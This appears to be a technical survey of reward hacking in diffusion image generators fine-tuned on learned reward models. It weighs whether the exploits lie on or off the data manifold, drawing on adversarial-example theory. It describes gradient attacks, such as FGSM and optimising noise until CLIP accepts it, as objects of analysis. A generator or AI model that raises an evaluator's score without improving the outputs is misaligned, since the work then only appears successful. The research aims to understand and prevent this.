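# Do generators trained on reward gradients exploit a reward model on or off the data manifold?

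## Evaluators, reward gradients and what it means to leave the data

Reward-gradient training adjusts the weights of one neural network, the generator, so that its outputs score higher on another, the evaluator. The weights are the numbers that determine the generator's behaviour. In the best-known cases the generator makes pictures from written prompts, and in others it makes proteins or strands of RNA. The evaluator takes one output and returns a number, the score, which its developers have fitted to human ratings or laboratory measurements.

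Training a generator on reward gradients tends to improve its pictures at first, but then the pictures get worse while the evaluator's score keeps rising. Researchers use the term reward hacking for a rise in the score without an improvement in the quality that the evaluator's developers wanted it to track. The bad pictures might be unlike anything in the evaluator's training data, so that its score means little, or they might be ordinary-looking pictures that it scores too highly.

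### How a score reaches the generator

In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator against several evaluators. The LAION aesthetic predictor rates pictures from 1 to 10. PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 were trained on people's choices between pairs of images generated for the same prompt. Such evaluators stand in for people because collecting human feedback during training is impractical, as Kim and Sim (2026) note in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*.

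The generator in both papers is a diffusion model. It starts from an image of pure random noise, $x_T$, and removes some of the noise at each of $T$ steps (50 in the experiments of Clark and colleagues) until a clean picture, $x_0$, remains. Write $\theta$ for the generator's weights, $c$ for the prompt and $r$ for the evaluator's score. Training maximizes the average score over prompts and starting noises:

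$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta,c,x_T),\,c)\,\big].$$

In each training step the generator draws a picture and the evaluator scores it. The training program then computes the reward gradient, $\nabla_{x_0} r$. This is an array the size of the picture, with one entry for every colour value of every pixel, and each entry gives the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for tracing how a network's output depends on its weights, carries the array back through the denoising steps:

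$$\nabla_\theta\, r=\Big(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0} r .$$

The weights then move a small distance in that direction. Clark and colleagues got the highest reward for a given amount of computing time by backpropagating through only the last denoising step.

Reinforcement learning, the main alternative, uses only the score: the generator makes many pictures, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Clark and colleagues maximized the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster with the gradient than with reinforcement learning. The gradient carries far more information, since a score is one number per picture and the reward gradient of a 512-by-512 colour image is 786,432 numbers. But people rated only whole pictures, and the gradient comes from whatever function the developers fitted to those ratings.

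Kim and Sim write $r^*$ for the true human preference, which $r$ only approximates. A general definition of what can go wrong between the two comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. Take two reward functions and a set of policies (a policy here is a generator), and let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be a policy's average reward under each function. The pair of reward functions is hackable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

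$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

In one example from Skalse and colleagues, a cleaning robot's owner values three rooms equally but rewards it only for the attic. Cleaning the attic then scores higher than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of reward functions is hackable unless the two rank all policies alike or one of them is constant. A learned evaluator is therefore almost always hackable in principle. However, the definition only concerns rankings and doesn't specify where the bad outputs lie relative to the data.

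### The resemblance to adversarial examples

Researchers used the same kind of gradient to fool image classifiers years before anyone trained image generators with it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes adversarial examples as inputs changed slightly, in the worst possible way, so that a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. In the paper's well-known panda example, which the radiology review *Convolutional neural networks* reprints, a network labels a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. When a faint pattern is added, the network labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees no difference.

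The recipe takes one step:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is. For the panda $\epsilon$ is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. Goodfellow and colleagues explain with a linear model how so little can do so much. If the input has $n$ entries and the model's weights have average size $m$, the perturbation shifts the model's output by $\epsilon m n$. That shift grows with $n$, while no single pixel ever changes by more than $\epsilon$.

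Replacing the loss with the evaluator's score gives $\nabla_x r$, the gradient from which every step of reward-gradient training starts. In one experiment, Clark and colleagues used reward-gradient training as an adversarial attack. Their reward was a classifier's score for the wrong class, so that a generator prompted with "mouse" would learn to make pictures that the classifier labels "cat". Kim and Sim treat reward hacking in general as an adversarial attack on the evaluator.

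The analogy is inexact in two ways. An attacker starts from a photograph and stays within a budget $\epsilon$, whereas plain reward-gradient training sets no limit on how far an image may drift. An attacker can also set each pixel freely, while training changes the generator's weights and so can change pixels only in ways that its architecture and weights allow. An adversarial example need not stay within a small budget under the broader definition quoted in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues also discuss "rubbish class" inputs, degenerate images such as random noise that a person would put in no category but a classifier may still label with confidence.

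### The data manifold

A 512-by-512 colour picture is a point in a space of 786,432 dimensions, and nearly all the points in that space look like static. Even the pixel-by-pixel average of two natural images is not a natural image, as *The Mathematical Foundations of Manifold Learning* (2020) points out. The manifold hypothesis, the subject of *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013), is that high-dimensional data tend to lie near a manifold of much lower dimension, meaning a smooth, usually curved surface inside the larger space. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of face photographs, where moving along the surface changes the pose or expression and always yields another face, while most points off the surface are meaningless, noisy images.

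The codimension is the dimension of the whole space minus that of the manifold, or the number of independent directions that lead off the data. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* mentions an empirical study in which patches of three by three pixels, which are points in nine dimensions, lay close to a two-dimensional surface, so the codimension is seven. For a full-size picture, it would be many thousands.

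*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the manifold hypothesis controversial for natural images but relays two arguments that it is at least roughly right. Every image has close neighbours, reached by changing its contrast or brightness, and random pixels almost never form a picture. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that a collection of separate manifolds of different dimensions fits common image datasets better than a single manifold. If so, the codimension varies from place to place, and the gaps between manifolds are also off the data. Real images lie near the manifolds rather than exactly on them, so any test for leaving the data needs a tolerance.

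### A definition for classifiers and one for scores

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, define an adversarial example that stays on the manifold. Let $p$ be the true data distribution, $f$ the classifier, and $\tilde{x}$ a changed version of an image $x$ whose label is $y$. Then $\tilde{x}$ is an on-manifold adversarial example if

$$f(\tilde{x})\neq y\quad\text{but}\quad p(y\mid\tilde{x})>p(y'\mid\tilde{x})\ \text{ for all } y'\neq y.$$

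The classifier's output has changed, although the true posterior, the real probability of each label for that image, still favours the old label. The definition needs this second condition to exclude cases where the correct label has also changed. For example, if the strokes of a handwritten 5 are bent until it really is a 6, a classifier that now outputs "6" is correct.

The formula never mentions the manifold. The posterior brings it in, because $p(y\mid\tilde{x})$ has no meaning where the data distribution has no density. To find such examples, which they did for several image classifiers, Stutz and colleagues moved the search from pixels to a short code $z$ that a decoder network turns into an image:

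$$\max_{\delta}\,L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big),\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon\qquad\text{becomes}\qquad\max_{\zeta}\,L\big(f(\mathrm{dec}(z+\zeta)),y\big),\ \|\zeta\|_\infty\le\eta .$$

The decoder's outputs lie on the data manifold to the extent that the decoder approximates it. An image generator is such a decoder, mapping noise to images. But reward-gradient training changes the generator's weights and not the noise, so the set of images it can produce also changes.

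An evaluator has no labels to get wrong, so the definition needs adapting. Let $x$ be the picture that the base model (the pretrained generator before any optimization) makes from some prompt and starting noise, and $\tilde{x}$ the picture that the optimized generator makes from the same two. Call $\tilde{x}$ an exploit if

$$r(\tilde{x},c)>r(x,c)\quad\text{and}\quad r^*(\tilde{x},c)\le r^*(x,c),$$

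so that the score went up and the picture got no better. It is an on-manifold exploit if its distance to the data manifold is within the tolerance, and an off-manifold exploit if it is not. The condition on $r^*$ does the work that the posterior did: it excludes pictures that score higher because they are better, the counterpart of the 5 that became a 6. The condition on distance has to be explicit this time. People can look at a field of static and dislike it, so $r^*$ has a value off the manifold, where the posterior had none.

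Nobody can measure $r^*$ for every picture, so researchers usually use a held-out evaluator, one that played no part in the optimization. Kim and Sim do this, but warn that it works only if the evaluators generalize in complementary ways, so that one makes up for another's weaknesses. Another difficulty is that the definition applies to one picture at a time, so it might miss a generator that collapses into making nearly the same high-scoring image repeatedly, which Clark and colleagues count as reward hacking.

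### Three meanings of "off the data"

Whether an output has left the data depends on which data one means, and writers on reward hacking mean at least three things.

One meaning of leaving the data is leaving the evaluator's own training data. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024) warn that, outside the data it was learned from, a learned reward can be high where the true reward is low. PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 were trained on generated pictures, so a good photograph may lie some way outside their training data.

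Another is the base model's distribution. Many methods add a KL penalty, a cost on how far the optimized generator's distribution $q$ has moved from the base model's distribution $p_{\text{pre}}$. Uehara and colleagues write the objective, and the distribution that exactly maximizes it, as

$$\max_q\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[r(x)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}}),\qquad p_r(x)\propto e^{\,r(x)/\alpha}\,p_{\text{pre}}(x).$$

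The solution $p_r$ is the tilted distribution. It is zero wherever $p_{\text{pre}}$ is zero, so the exact optimum never leaves the base model's support. It can still concentrate on images that the base model generates one time in a million. How probable an image is under the base model also depends on whether one fixes the prompt. A cat portrait is a common output of an image generator overall but a very improbable one for a prompt about foxes. Leaving the base model's distribution is not always a fault. *GARDO* (2025) treats the base model as a possibly suboptimal anchor and counts the discovery of new states beyond the initial data as a gain.

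The remaining sense is what people find plausible, which can differ from the other two. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) defines out-of-distribution reward hacking by density, as samples that score very high and lie away from the high-probability regions of the training data. It adds that such samples are often full of high-frequency noise or of artifacts that people cannot perceive or make sense of. If people cannot perceive an artifact, the picture still looks plausible to them, however improbable its pixels are.

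The invented cases below all answer the prompt "a fox in the snow", and each scores higher than the base model's usual picture.

| Output | Resembles the evaluator's training data? | Probable under the base model? | Plausible to people? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary fox photograph with a pixel pattern too faint to see | No | No | Yes | Off-manifold exploit |
| Coloured speckle with no fox in it | No | No | No | Off-manifold exploit |
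| A fox in postcard colours that viewers find gaudy | Yes | Yes | Yes | On-manifold exploit |
| A handsome portrait of a cat | Yes | Overall yes, for this prompt no | Yes, but it is the wrong animal | On-manifold exploit |
| A murky night photograph from a trail camera, which viewers like less than the usual picture | No | Yes, though rarely | Yes | On-manifold exploit |
| A cut-paper fox that viewers love | No | No | Yes | No exploit: the picture is better |

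The trail-camera photograph causes the most confusion because it is a plausible picture that lies outside the evaluator's training data and scores too high. One person could call it on-manifold and another off-manifold, and both would be correct. It is clearer to use these terms only for the manifold of real pictures, and to name the evaluator's training data or the base model when referring to those.

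### The two answers

If generators exploit the reward model off the manifold, the reward gradient points largely in directions in which no rated picture ever varied, and the generator learns to follow it. Its outputs should then contain patterns that belong to no object, such as speckle, grids or stray texture, and should move farther from the manifold as the score rises. Replacing each output with the nearest ordinary picture should remove most of the gain in score. A generator that cannot leave the manifold should hardly hack the reward at all.

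If generators exploit the reward model on the data manifold, the reward model is wrong about ordinary pictures. Perhaps raters liked strong colours or a single central subject, the reward model learned this preference as a general rule, and training pushed the trait past the point where anyone still likes it. The outputs should look like competent pictures that resemble one another. Their distance from the data should be normal, and the nearest ordinary picture should score about as well as the output. Confining the generator to the manifold should not help much, but new ratings of these outputs should.

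Several common observations fit both on-manifold and off-manifold exploitation. Either kind can raise the reward score while viewers' opinion of the images falls. An image's probability under the base model could drop because the image is static, which is off the manifold, or because it contains a very rare shade of orange, which is on it. Checking whether a held-out judge disagrees with the reward model is not decisive either, since a judge trained on similar ratings may share an on-manifold error, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that an adversarial example for one network often fools others. Both kinds could also occur in a single training run, if the generator first exaggerates a trait that the raters liked and leaves the manifold only once further exaggeration no longer raises the score.

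## Theory: where a learned evaluator is likely to be wrong

Most of the theory on this question concerns image classifiers, where an error is a wrong label. Theorists have placed these errors both on and off the data manifold. Nearly all their proofs use small networks and idealised data.

### Why ratings leave the evaluator free across the data

The simplest possible evaluator is linear: $r(x)=w\cdot x$, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that every rated picture lies in a flat subspace $P$ of pixel space, and let $v$ be any vector perpendicular to $P$. Then for every rated picture

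$$(w+v)\cdot x = w\cdot x + v\cdot x = w\cdot x .$$

The weights $w$ and $w+v$ produce identical scores on all the rated pictures, so no number of ratings can distinguish them. But their reward gradients are $w$ and $w+v$, and $v$ can be arbitrarily large. Ratings determine the gradient's component along $P$ but not its components perpendicular to $P$. The number of undetermined components is the codimension of $P$.

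Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, make a similar argument for curved manifolds and nonlinear classifiers. Around the data manifold $\mathcal{M}$ they draw a tube, the set of all points within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. A classifier withstands every attack of size $\epsilon$ only if it is right throughout the tube. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions and the input space has $d$, the tube has all $d$ of them. A common defence is to train the classifier to be right inside a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around each of the $|X|$ training examples. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, as long as the tube is too thin to run into itself, these balls fill only a small share of it:

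$$\frac{\mathrm{vol}\,X^{\epsilon}}{\mathrm{vol}\,\mathcal{M}^{\epsilon}}\ \in\ \mathcal{O}\!\left(\Big(\frac{2\pi}{d-k}\Big)^{k/2}\,\frac{\epsilon^{k}}{\mathrm{vol}_k\,\mathcal{M}}\,|X|\right).$$

The bound has the codimension $d-k$ in its denominator, raised to the power $k/2$, so for a 20-dimensional manifold, each doubling of the codimension divides the bound by about a thousand. The number of examples needed to cover the manifold doesn't depend on the codimension. A classifier can therefore label every real image correctly while being unconstrained in most of the tube.

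The same paper shows that high codimension does not make errors inevitable. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example, labels the whole tube correctly if the examples are dense enough along the manifold. In one construction, it needs fewer examples than the ball-based method by a factor of at least $2^{k/2}$. So errors off the manifold depend on how the learning method extrapolates. However, an evaluator that gave each picture the rating of the nearest rated picture would be useless for reward-gradient training, because its score would be locally constant almost everywhere and its gradient would be zero there.

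### What gradient descent leaves in the weights

Neural networks extrapolate in a particular way, and Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, work it out for a network with one hidden layer. Theirs is the result closest to an evaluator, because the network outputs a single number:

$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_i\,\max(0,\;w_i\cdot x).$$

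The network has $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units. The entries of each $w_i$ start as random numbers with variance $1/d$, and each $u_i$ is fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. Gradient descent trains the $w_i$ to separate two classes. The data lie in a subspace $P$ of dimension $d-\ell$, so its codimension is $\ell$.

The proof starts from the form of the training updates. Each update to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, and since all of those lie in $P$, the update does too. The part of $w_i$ perpendicular to $P$ therefore keeps its random starting value for the whole of training. Now take any point $x_0$ in $P$ and let $a$ be the number of hidden units active there. The gradient at $x_0$ is the sum of $u_iw_i$ over the active units. Its perpendicular part is a sum of $a$ random vectors with an expected squared length of $a\ell/(md)$. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$, the actual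 squared length is no less than half of that:

$$\Big\|\Pi_{P^{\perp}}\,\frac{\partial N(x_0)}{\partial x}\Big\|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{a\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}} .$$

Here $\Pi_{P^\perp}$ keeps the part of a vector perpendicular to $P$. The bound depends on the fraction of active units and the fraction of dimensions that lead off the data. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, have 3,072 values each, and Melamed and colleagues found that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance. If one treats the other 2,856 as off the data and assumes that half the units are active, the bound is about 0.48. An image with pixel values around 1 has a length of about 55, and the network's output near its decision boundary grows only as a power of $\log d$. By this rough estimate, a move much shorter than the image's length is enough to change the output completely.

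In an evaluator of this form, part of the reward gradient at every ordinary picture would be left over from the random initial weights and contain no information about what people like. Melamed and colleagues also prove that a short move perpendicular to $P$ can flip the network's label, and that the same move works for many inputs. That theorem requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, so for CIFAR-10-sized images it covers only networks with at most about eight hidden units. The bound on the gradient has no such restriction. Smaller starting weights reduce the leftover part. So does a penalty on large weights, which shrinks every weight at each step, because training on the data can offset this shrinkage only within $P$.

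Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect disappears if training continues to convergence, because the perpendicular weights then stop contributing to the output. They concede that it matters in practice, since training stops before then. Their own explanation also holds at convergence. They model the data as clusters, each with a low-dimensional shape and a small random displacement in all $D$ input dimensions. The weights of a network trained to convergence are combinations of the training inputs, so they include these displacements. On real data the displacement is the same for the whole cluster and acts like a harmless constant, but an attacker can vary it.

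Under these assumptions, Haldar and colleagues prove that the network labels new points from the clusters correctly with high probability and that nearby attacks exist both on and off the data manifold. As the gap between the input dimension and the data's own dimension grows, the largest change the off-manifold attack must make to any single pixel shrinks towards zero, while for the on-manifold attack it levels off at a constant. Measured by Euclidean length, however, the on-manifold attack is about as short as the off-manifold one, or a little shorter. The Euclidean result may matter more for a generator with no limit on how much it changes each pixel.

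Two of their experiments separate the effect of the gap from that of the images' content. In the first, they added plain grey borders to handwritten digits, which adds pixels but no information, and the trained network became easier to attack. In the second, they trained classifiers to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The number of inputs rose from 12,288 to 307,200 while the estimated dimension of the data stayed at about 30, and the classifiers for larger images were more vulnerable.

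### Errors on the manifold

A model's errors can be close to typical data points and still lie on the data manifold. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.3. The spheres are the data manifold, so it is clear whether a point is on it. After training on 50 million points, one network made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors by following the gradient and rescaling the point at each step to keep it on its sphere. They found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

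Their theorem explains why errors that are so rare can be so close. Let $p\ge 0.5$ be the classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere, $E$ the set of points it gets wrong, $d(E)$ the average distance from a random point to the nearest error, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Then for any model whatever,

$$d(E)\ \le\ \mathcal{O}\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

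With an error rate of 1% and $n=500$, the limit $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)/\sqrt{500}$ is about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in a million raises it only to about 0.21. Errors are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface extends almost to the equator. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained came close to this limit.

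The formula uses the dimension of the data, not the number of pixels, so the theorem is weaker for photographs, whose manifold may have only a few dozen dimensions. If the manifold were a sphere in 20 dimensions, the same 1% error rate would put the nearest error about 0.5 away, more than a third of the typical distance between two random points. Gilmer and colleagues found no errors when they searched spheres with fewer than 100 dimensions. Stutz and colleagues did find on-manifold errors in real image classifiers, but the sphere results don't show that every photograph has one very near it.

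The same paper also trains a simpler network, whose output is a weighted sum of 500 squared coordinates. This network classifies perfectly only if all 500 weights fall between $1/1.3^2$ and 1. After training on a million examples, most of the weights were outside this range, yet the network made no errors in 20 million trials because the large errors in its weights cancelled out on typical points. An evaluator might similarly fit its ratings while overrating some features and underrating others. The reward gradient would then push the generator toward the overrated features, and its pictures could exaggerate them while remaining quite ordinary.

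In *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability*, Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) redefine on-manifold features as those that vary a lot in the data and off-manifold features as those that vary little. In their example, a classifier has to tell birds from insects. Wing length, an on-manifold feature, separates most of them, but a hummingbird's wings are shorter than those of some insects. The presence of a beak, an off-manifold feature that hardly varies within each class, settles these cases.

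Gradient descent learns the off-manifold feature much more slowly than the on-manifold one. In the linear models that Haldar and colleagues analyse, the number of steps needed to learn the off-manifold weights contains the factor $(\sigma_{\parallel}/\sigma_{\perp})^2$, where $\sigma_\parallel$ and $\sigma_\perp$ are the spreads of the on-manifold and off-manifold features. If the off-manifold feature varies a hundredth as much, learning its weights takes on the order of 10,000 times as many steps. When the classes overlap on the manifold, the training loss falls quickly to a level set by the overlap and then improves slowly. Training therefore looks finished while the boundary is still badly placed in the off-manifold direction, which causes errors off the manifold.

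They tested it by training ordinary classifiers for up to 1,000 passes through the data, with a method that adjusts its step size to the curvature of the loss. About 80% of handwritten digits then withstood an attack that only 3.5% withstand after ordinary training, according to an earlier report they quote. The 80% figure needs checking with stronger attacks, because this attack follows the gradient of the loss, and after such long training the loss is almost zero, so the gradient may be too small to guide the attack. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, didn't improve at all.

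The redefinition also changes what counts as leaving the data manifold. A picture of an animal with the wrong beak could lie on the manifold in the usual sense, because beaks are a real feature of animals. For an evaluator, the comparable feature might be the number of fingers on a hand, which varies little between pictures but matters a lot to the people rating them.

### The dimpled manifold model

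In the codimension argument, the classifier is wrong near the data because no example constrained it there. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose that training itself produces the problem. In their model, training pushes the decision boundary wherever it is on the wrong side of an example. In a fast early phase, most of these pushes move the boundary towards the data manifold, until it lies close to the manifold. In a slower second phase, the boundary develops shallow dimples that pass just below the examples of one class and just above those of the other.

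Dimples can be shallow only if the network's confidence changes steeply perpendicular to the manifold, so training favours a large gradient in that direction. The nearest point with the opposite label is then a tiny step off the manifold, even if real examples of that class are far away. This would explain why adversarial patterns look like noise and don't resemble the target class. Shamir and colleagues show the two phases in two- and three-dimensional examples. When they trained a deep network on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary dropped over the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. Adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the manifold were also much shorter than those along it.

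Gilmer and colleagues attribute nearby errors on the spheres to the small part of the manifold that the classifier still gets wrong, whereas a dimpled boundary can classify every point on the manifold correctly and still be a tiny step away from all of them. Shamir and colleagues suggest that the two accounts are related, since in high dimensions even a random boundary starts out close to the data. No theorem supports their dimpled model for deep networks, though Melamed and colleagues later proved that large gradients perpendicular to the manifold exist for two-layer networks when the manifold is flat.

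An evaluator has no decision boundary to bend, but the same reasoning might apply. Developers often train evaluators on choices between two pictures, so the evaluator must learn to score one above the other even when they look much alike. That would be easier if the score changed steeply in directions off the data manifold. If training produces such a slope, the reward gradient would point mostly off the manifold, even where the evaluator ranks ordinary pictures correctly.

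### How much of image space a classifier accepts

The accounts so far concern inputs near the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) instead studies the whole set of inputs that a network confidently places in a class. It defines the network's perceptual manifold for class $c$ as all images $x$ with $p(c\mid x)>0.9$, where $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$.

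To draw a sample from this set, they start from an image in which every pixel value is random. They move it a small step in the direction that raises $\ln p(c\mid x)$, clip the pixel values back into their allowed range, and repeat until the network's confidence passes the threshold. From many such samples they estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_D$ of the samples along their principal directions:

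$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

One estimate of the samples' dimension equals 1 if they vary only along one line and $D$ if they vary equally in every direction. The other estimate uses the ratio of each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours. With a realistic number of samples, it gives only a lower bound for sets of high dimension.

| Network and class | Input dimension | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, images the network accepts |
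|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Ordinary classifier, ImageNet photographs | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, small images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| CLIP, full size, prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |
| CLIP, full size, a string of random letters | 150,528 | no such images | about the same as for real prompts |

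The nearest-neighbour estimates are consistent with this. For CIFAR-10, they are about 20 for natural images and at least 500 for the images the network accepts, nearly all of which look like static.

A short calculation connects these dimensions to adversarial examples. Salvatore and colleagues replace the perceptual manifold with a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a cube of $D$ dimensions, and derive the expected squared distance to it from a random point:

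$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{dist}^2\big]\ \approx\ \frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2 .$$

The squared difference between two random points averages 1/6 per coordinate. The term $(D-d)/6$ sums this over the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The other term is the remaining distance within the ellipsoid's own directions, if the point lies beyond its effective radius $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Any image is therefore closer to a class that extends in more directions. With 3,072 input dimensions, the squared distance is about 500 for an ellipsoid of low dimension and about 50 for one that fills the space.

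Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, ranging from undefended to some of the most attack-resistant available. More resistant networks had lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and random images lay farther from those manifolds, as the ellipsoid formula predicts. Even the most resistant networks had a participation ratio of about 250, roughly 25 times that of natural images. A few of the images these networks accepted were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer, and these came from the classes with the lowest dimensions. This is a correlation across networks that other researchers had trained in different ways, so it doesn't show that lowering the dimension alone would make a network resistant.

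The comparison with natural images is less direct than it looks. For any continuous score, the set of images above a threshold contains a small ball around each of its points, so it strictly has the full dimension of the space. This is true of the images people would call cats, including cartoons and grainy photographs, as well as those a network classifies as cats. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread, which depends on where the search starts. Uniform random images already have a participation ratio of 3,072, so if the search needs only a short move to reach high confidence, its results will spread about as widely as the images it started from. A value of 3,060 may therefore mostly reflect that the move was short. Such short moves are still striking, and Salvatore and colleagues found them to be slightly shorter when the search started from natural photographs.

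### CLIP and the evaluators built on it

The measurements on CLIP matter most for image generators. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for captions, trained to map matching images and captions to nearby vectors. Salvatore and colleagues score an image $x$ against a text $t$ by the cosine of the angle between their vectors and accept it at 0.6 or above. Natural photographs typically get about 0.3 for a simple matching prompt, and white noise gets about 0.25. Starting from noise and following the gradient of the score, they reached 0.6 for every prompt they tried, including random letters, and the resulting images still looked like noise.

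All three evaluators that Clark and colleagues used are built on CLIP. The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network that takes CLIP's image vector as input. PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices, and both still score a picture by how well its vector matches the prompt's. ImageReward, another common evaluator, is built on BLIP, a different image-and-text model.

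The model that PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 started from presumably gave some images of static about twice the score of a good photograph. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have corrected these scores, because raters chose between generated pictures, not fields of noise. These are inferences, since Salvatore and colleagues measured one of the smaller versions of the original CLIP and none of the fine-tuned evaluators. The inference is weaker for the LAION predictor, which ignores the prompt and scores the image vector by its own rule.

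A generator may not produce such static, because Salvatore and colleagues changed the pixels directly, whereas a generator can change them only through its weights. Their results also don't show how accurate these evaluators are on ordinary pictures, so they aren't evidence for or against the on-manifold explanation.

### From labels to scores

The gradient bound of Melamed and colleagues transfers to evaluators almost unchanged. Their proof uses the logistic loss only to establish that each update is a sum of training inputs, which also holds when developers fit a network to numerical ratings or to choices between pairs. The theorems on nearby errors need more work because they count wrong labels. One could instead count a picture as an error if the evaluator overrates it by more than a chosen margin. A result like the one for the spheres would then imply that most ordinary pictures have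 an overrated one nearby, if the manifold had enough dimensions. But it would not show how far the overrating exceeds the margin, and the distance to an overrated picture matters less when there is no limit on how far the generator can move.

The networks in the proofs are also far simpler than real image evaluators. They are linear or have one hidden layer, and their data lie in flat subspaces, clusters or spheres. An image evaluator is a deep network pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. Fitting it to ratings would then leave the pretrained weights, rather than random ones, in the directions perpendicular to the data. The reward gradient can also be nonzero in fewer of these directions than the codimension suggests, because CLIP models of this type first shrink the picture to 224 by 224 pixels. This reduces a 512-by-512 picture from 786,432 numbers to 150,528, so the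 gradient is zero in at least four-fifths of the original picture's dimensions. The remaining 150,000 or so dimensions still far outnumber the few dozen of the data.

None of the theorems compares the sizes of the reward gradient's components along and perpendicular to the data manifold, so they can't settle whether exploits are mainly on or off it. Melamed and colleagues prove a lower bound for the perpendicular component but give no bound for the component along the manifold, which could be larger. Following that component would improve the picture if it is correct, but would lead to on-manifold exploits if it is mistaken. The theorems also describe points on or near the data, and the proportions may change during training because a generator may move far from where it began over thousands of steps.

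## Theory: what a generator lets through when it is trained on reward gradients

The reward gradient at an ordinary image may point mostly off the data manifold, but the generator's next image need not move in that direction, because training changes the generator's weights, not the pixels directly. How much the off-manifold part of the gradient changes the generator's images therefore depends on the generator as well as the reward model.

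### One training step

Write $x=G(\theta,z)$ for the generator's picture, where $z$ stands for the prompt and the starting noise together, and $g=\nabla_x r$ for the reward gradient. Let $J=\partial x/\partial\theta$ be the Jacobian, a matrix with a row for every colour value in the picture and a column for every weight. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\eta J^\top g$. To first order, a change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights changes the picture by $J\,\Delta\theta$, so

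$$\Delta x\ \approx\ \eta\,JJ^{\top}g .$$

If no small change of the weights can produce some pixel pattern $u$, then $J^\top u=0$, and the step doesn't move the picture along $u$ at all, however steeply the score rises that way. Other patterns get through in proportion to the eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$. Suppose that one eigenvector runs along the data with eigenvalue $k_{\text{on}}$ and another runs off the data with eigenvalue $k_{\text{off}}$. Then

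$$\frac{\Delta x_{\text{off}}}{\Delta x_{\text{on}}}=\frac{k_{\text{off}}}{k_{\text{on}}}\cdot\frac{g_{\text{off}}}{g_{\text{on}}} .$$

The results on codimension and leftover random weights concern the last factor, the evaluator's slopes. The generator supplies the other one.

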